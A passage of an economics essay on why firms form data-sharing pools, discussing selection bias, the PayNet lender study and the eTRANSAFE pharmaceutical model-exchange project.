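The data pools with a public record are probably more favourable to sharing than the average attempt would be. Suppose 20 groups of firms consider creating a pool. Members would gain 10 each in ten of the groups and lose 5 each in the other ten. If the firms judge correctly, only the first ten pools form. The average gain in those pools is 10, but across all 20 groups it would have been 2.5.

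The PayNet study covers 218 lenders, all of which eventually joined. Liberti and colleagues couldn't observe lenders that never shared their records, including two of the ten largest in the industry, so their estimates of what non-members lost come from lenders that had not joined yet. If some lenders stayed out permanently because they were losing few customers, the true average loss from staying out would be smaller than the estimates. Because the sample excludes lenders that never joined, 5.2 years also understates how long a typical lender would take to join.

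Consumer lenders shared payment records for decades before equipment lenders did, although both had similar reasons to want them. Large information companies such as Dun & Bradstreet and Experian already sold data about businesses during that time, but they didn't collect loan repayment records or require lenders to share data in return. Equipment lenders evidently valued the information, since they joined once PayNet offered suitable rules. Liberti and colleagues also cite theory suggesting that technological advances encourage sharing, so cheaper computing may have helped.

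The Ames project began as an attempt to pool raw data. Companies in eTRANSAFE, a research partnership on drug safety, had already shared more than 10,000 safety studies, and they considered combining the data from which each trained its own toxicity models. They saw that a joint collection would cover more types of compound at no additional cost, but many of the structures were confidential, so they exchanged models instead. Firms that find a shared document store too risky may make the same choice, and the rejected store might be mentioned publicly only in a paper on another subject.
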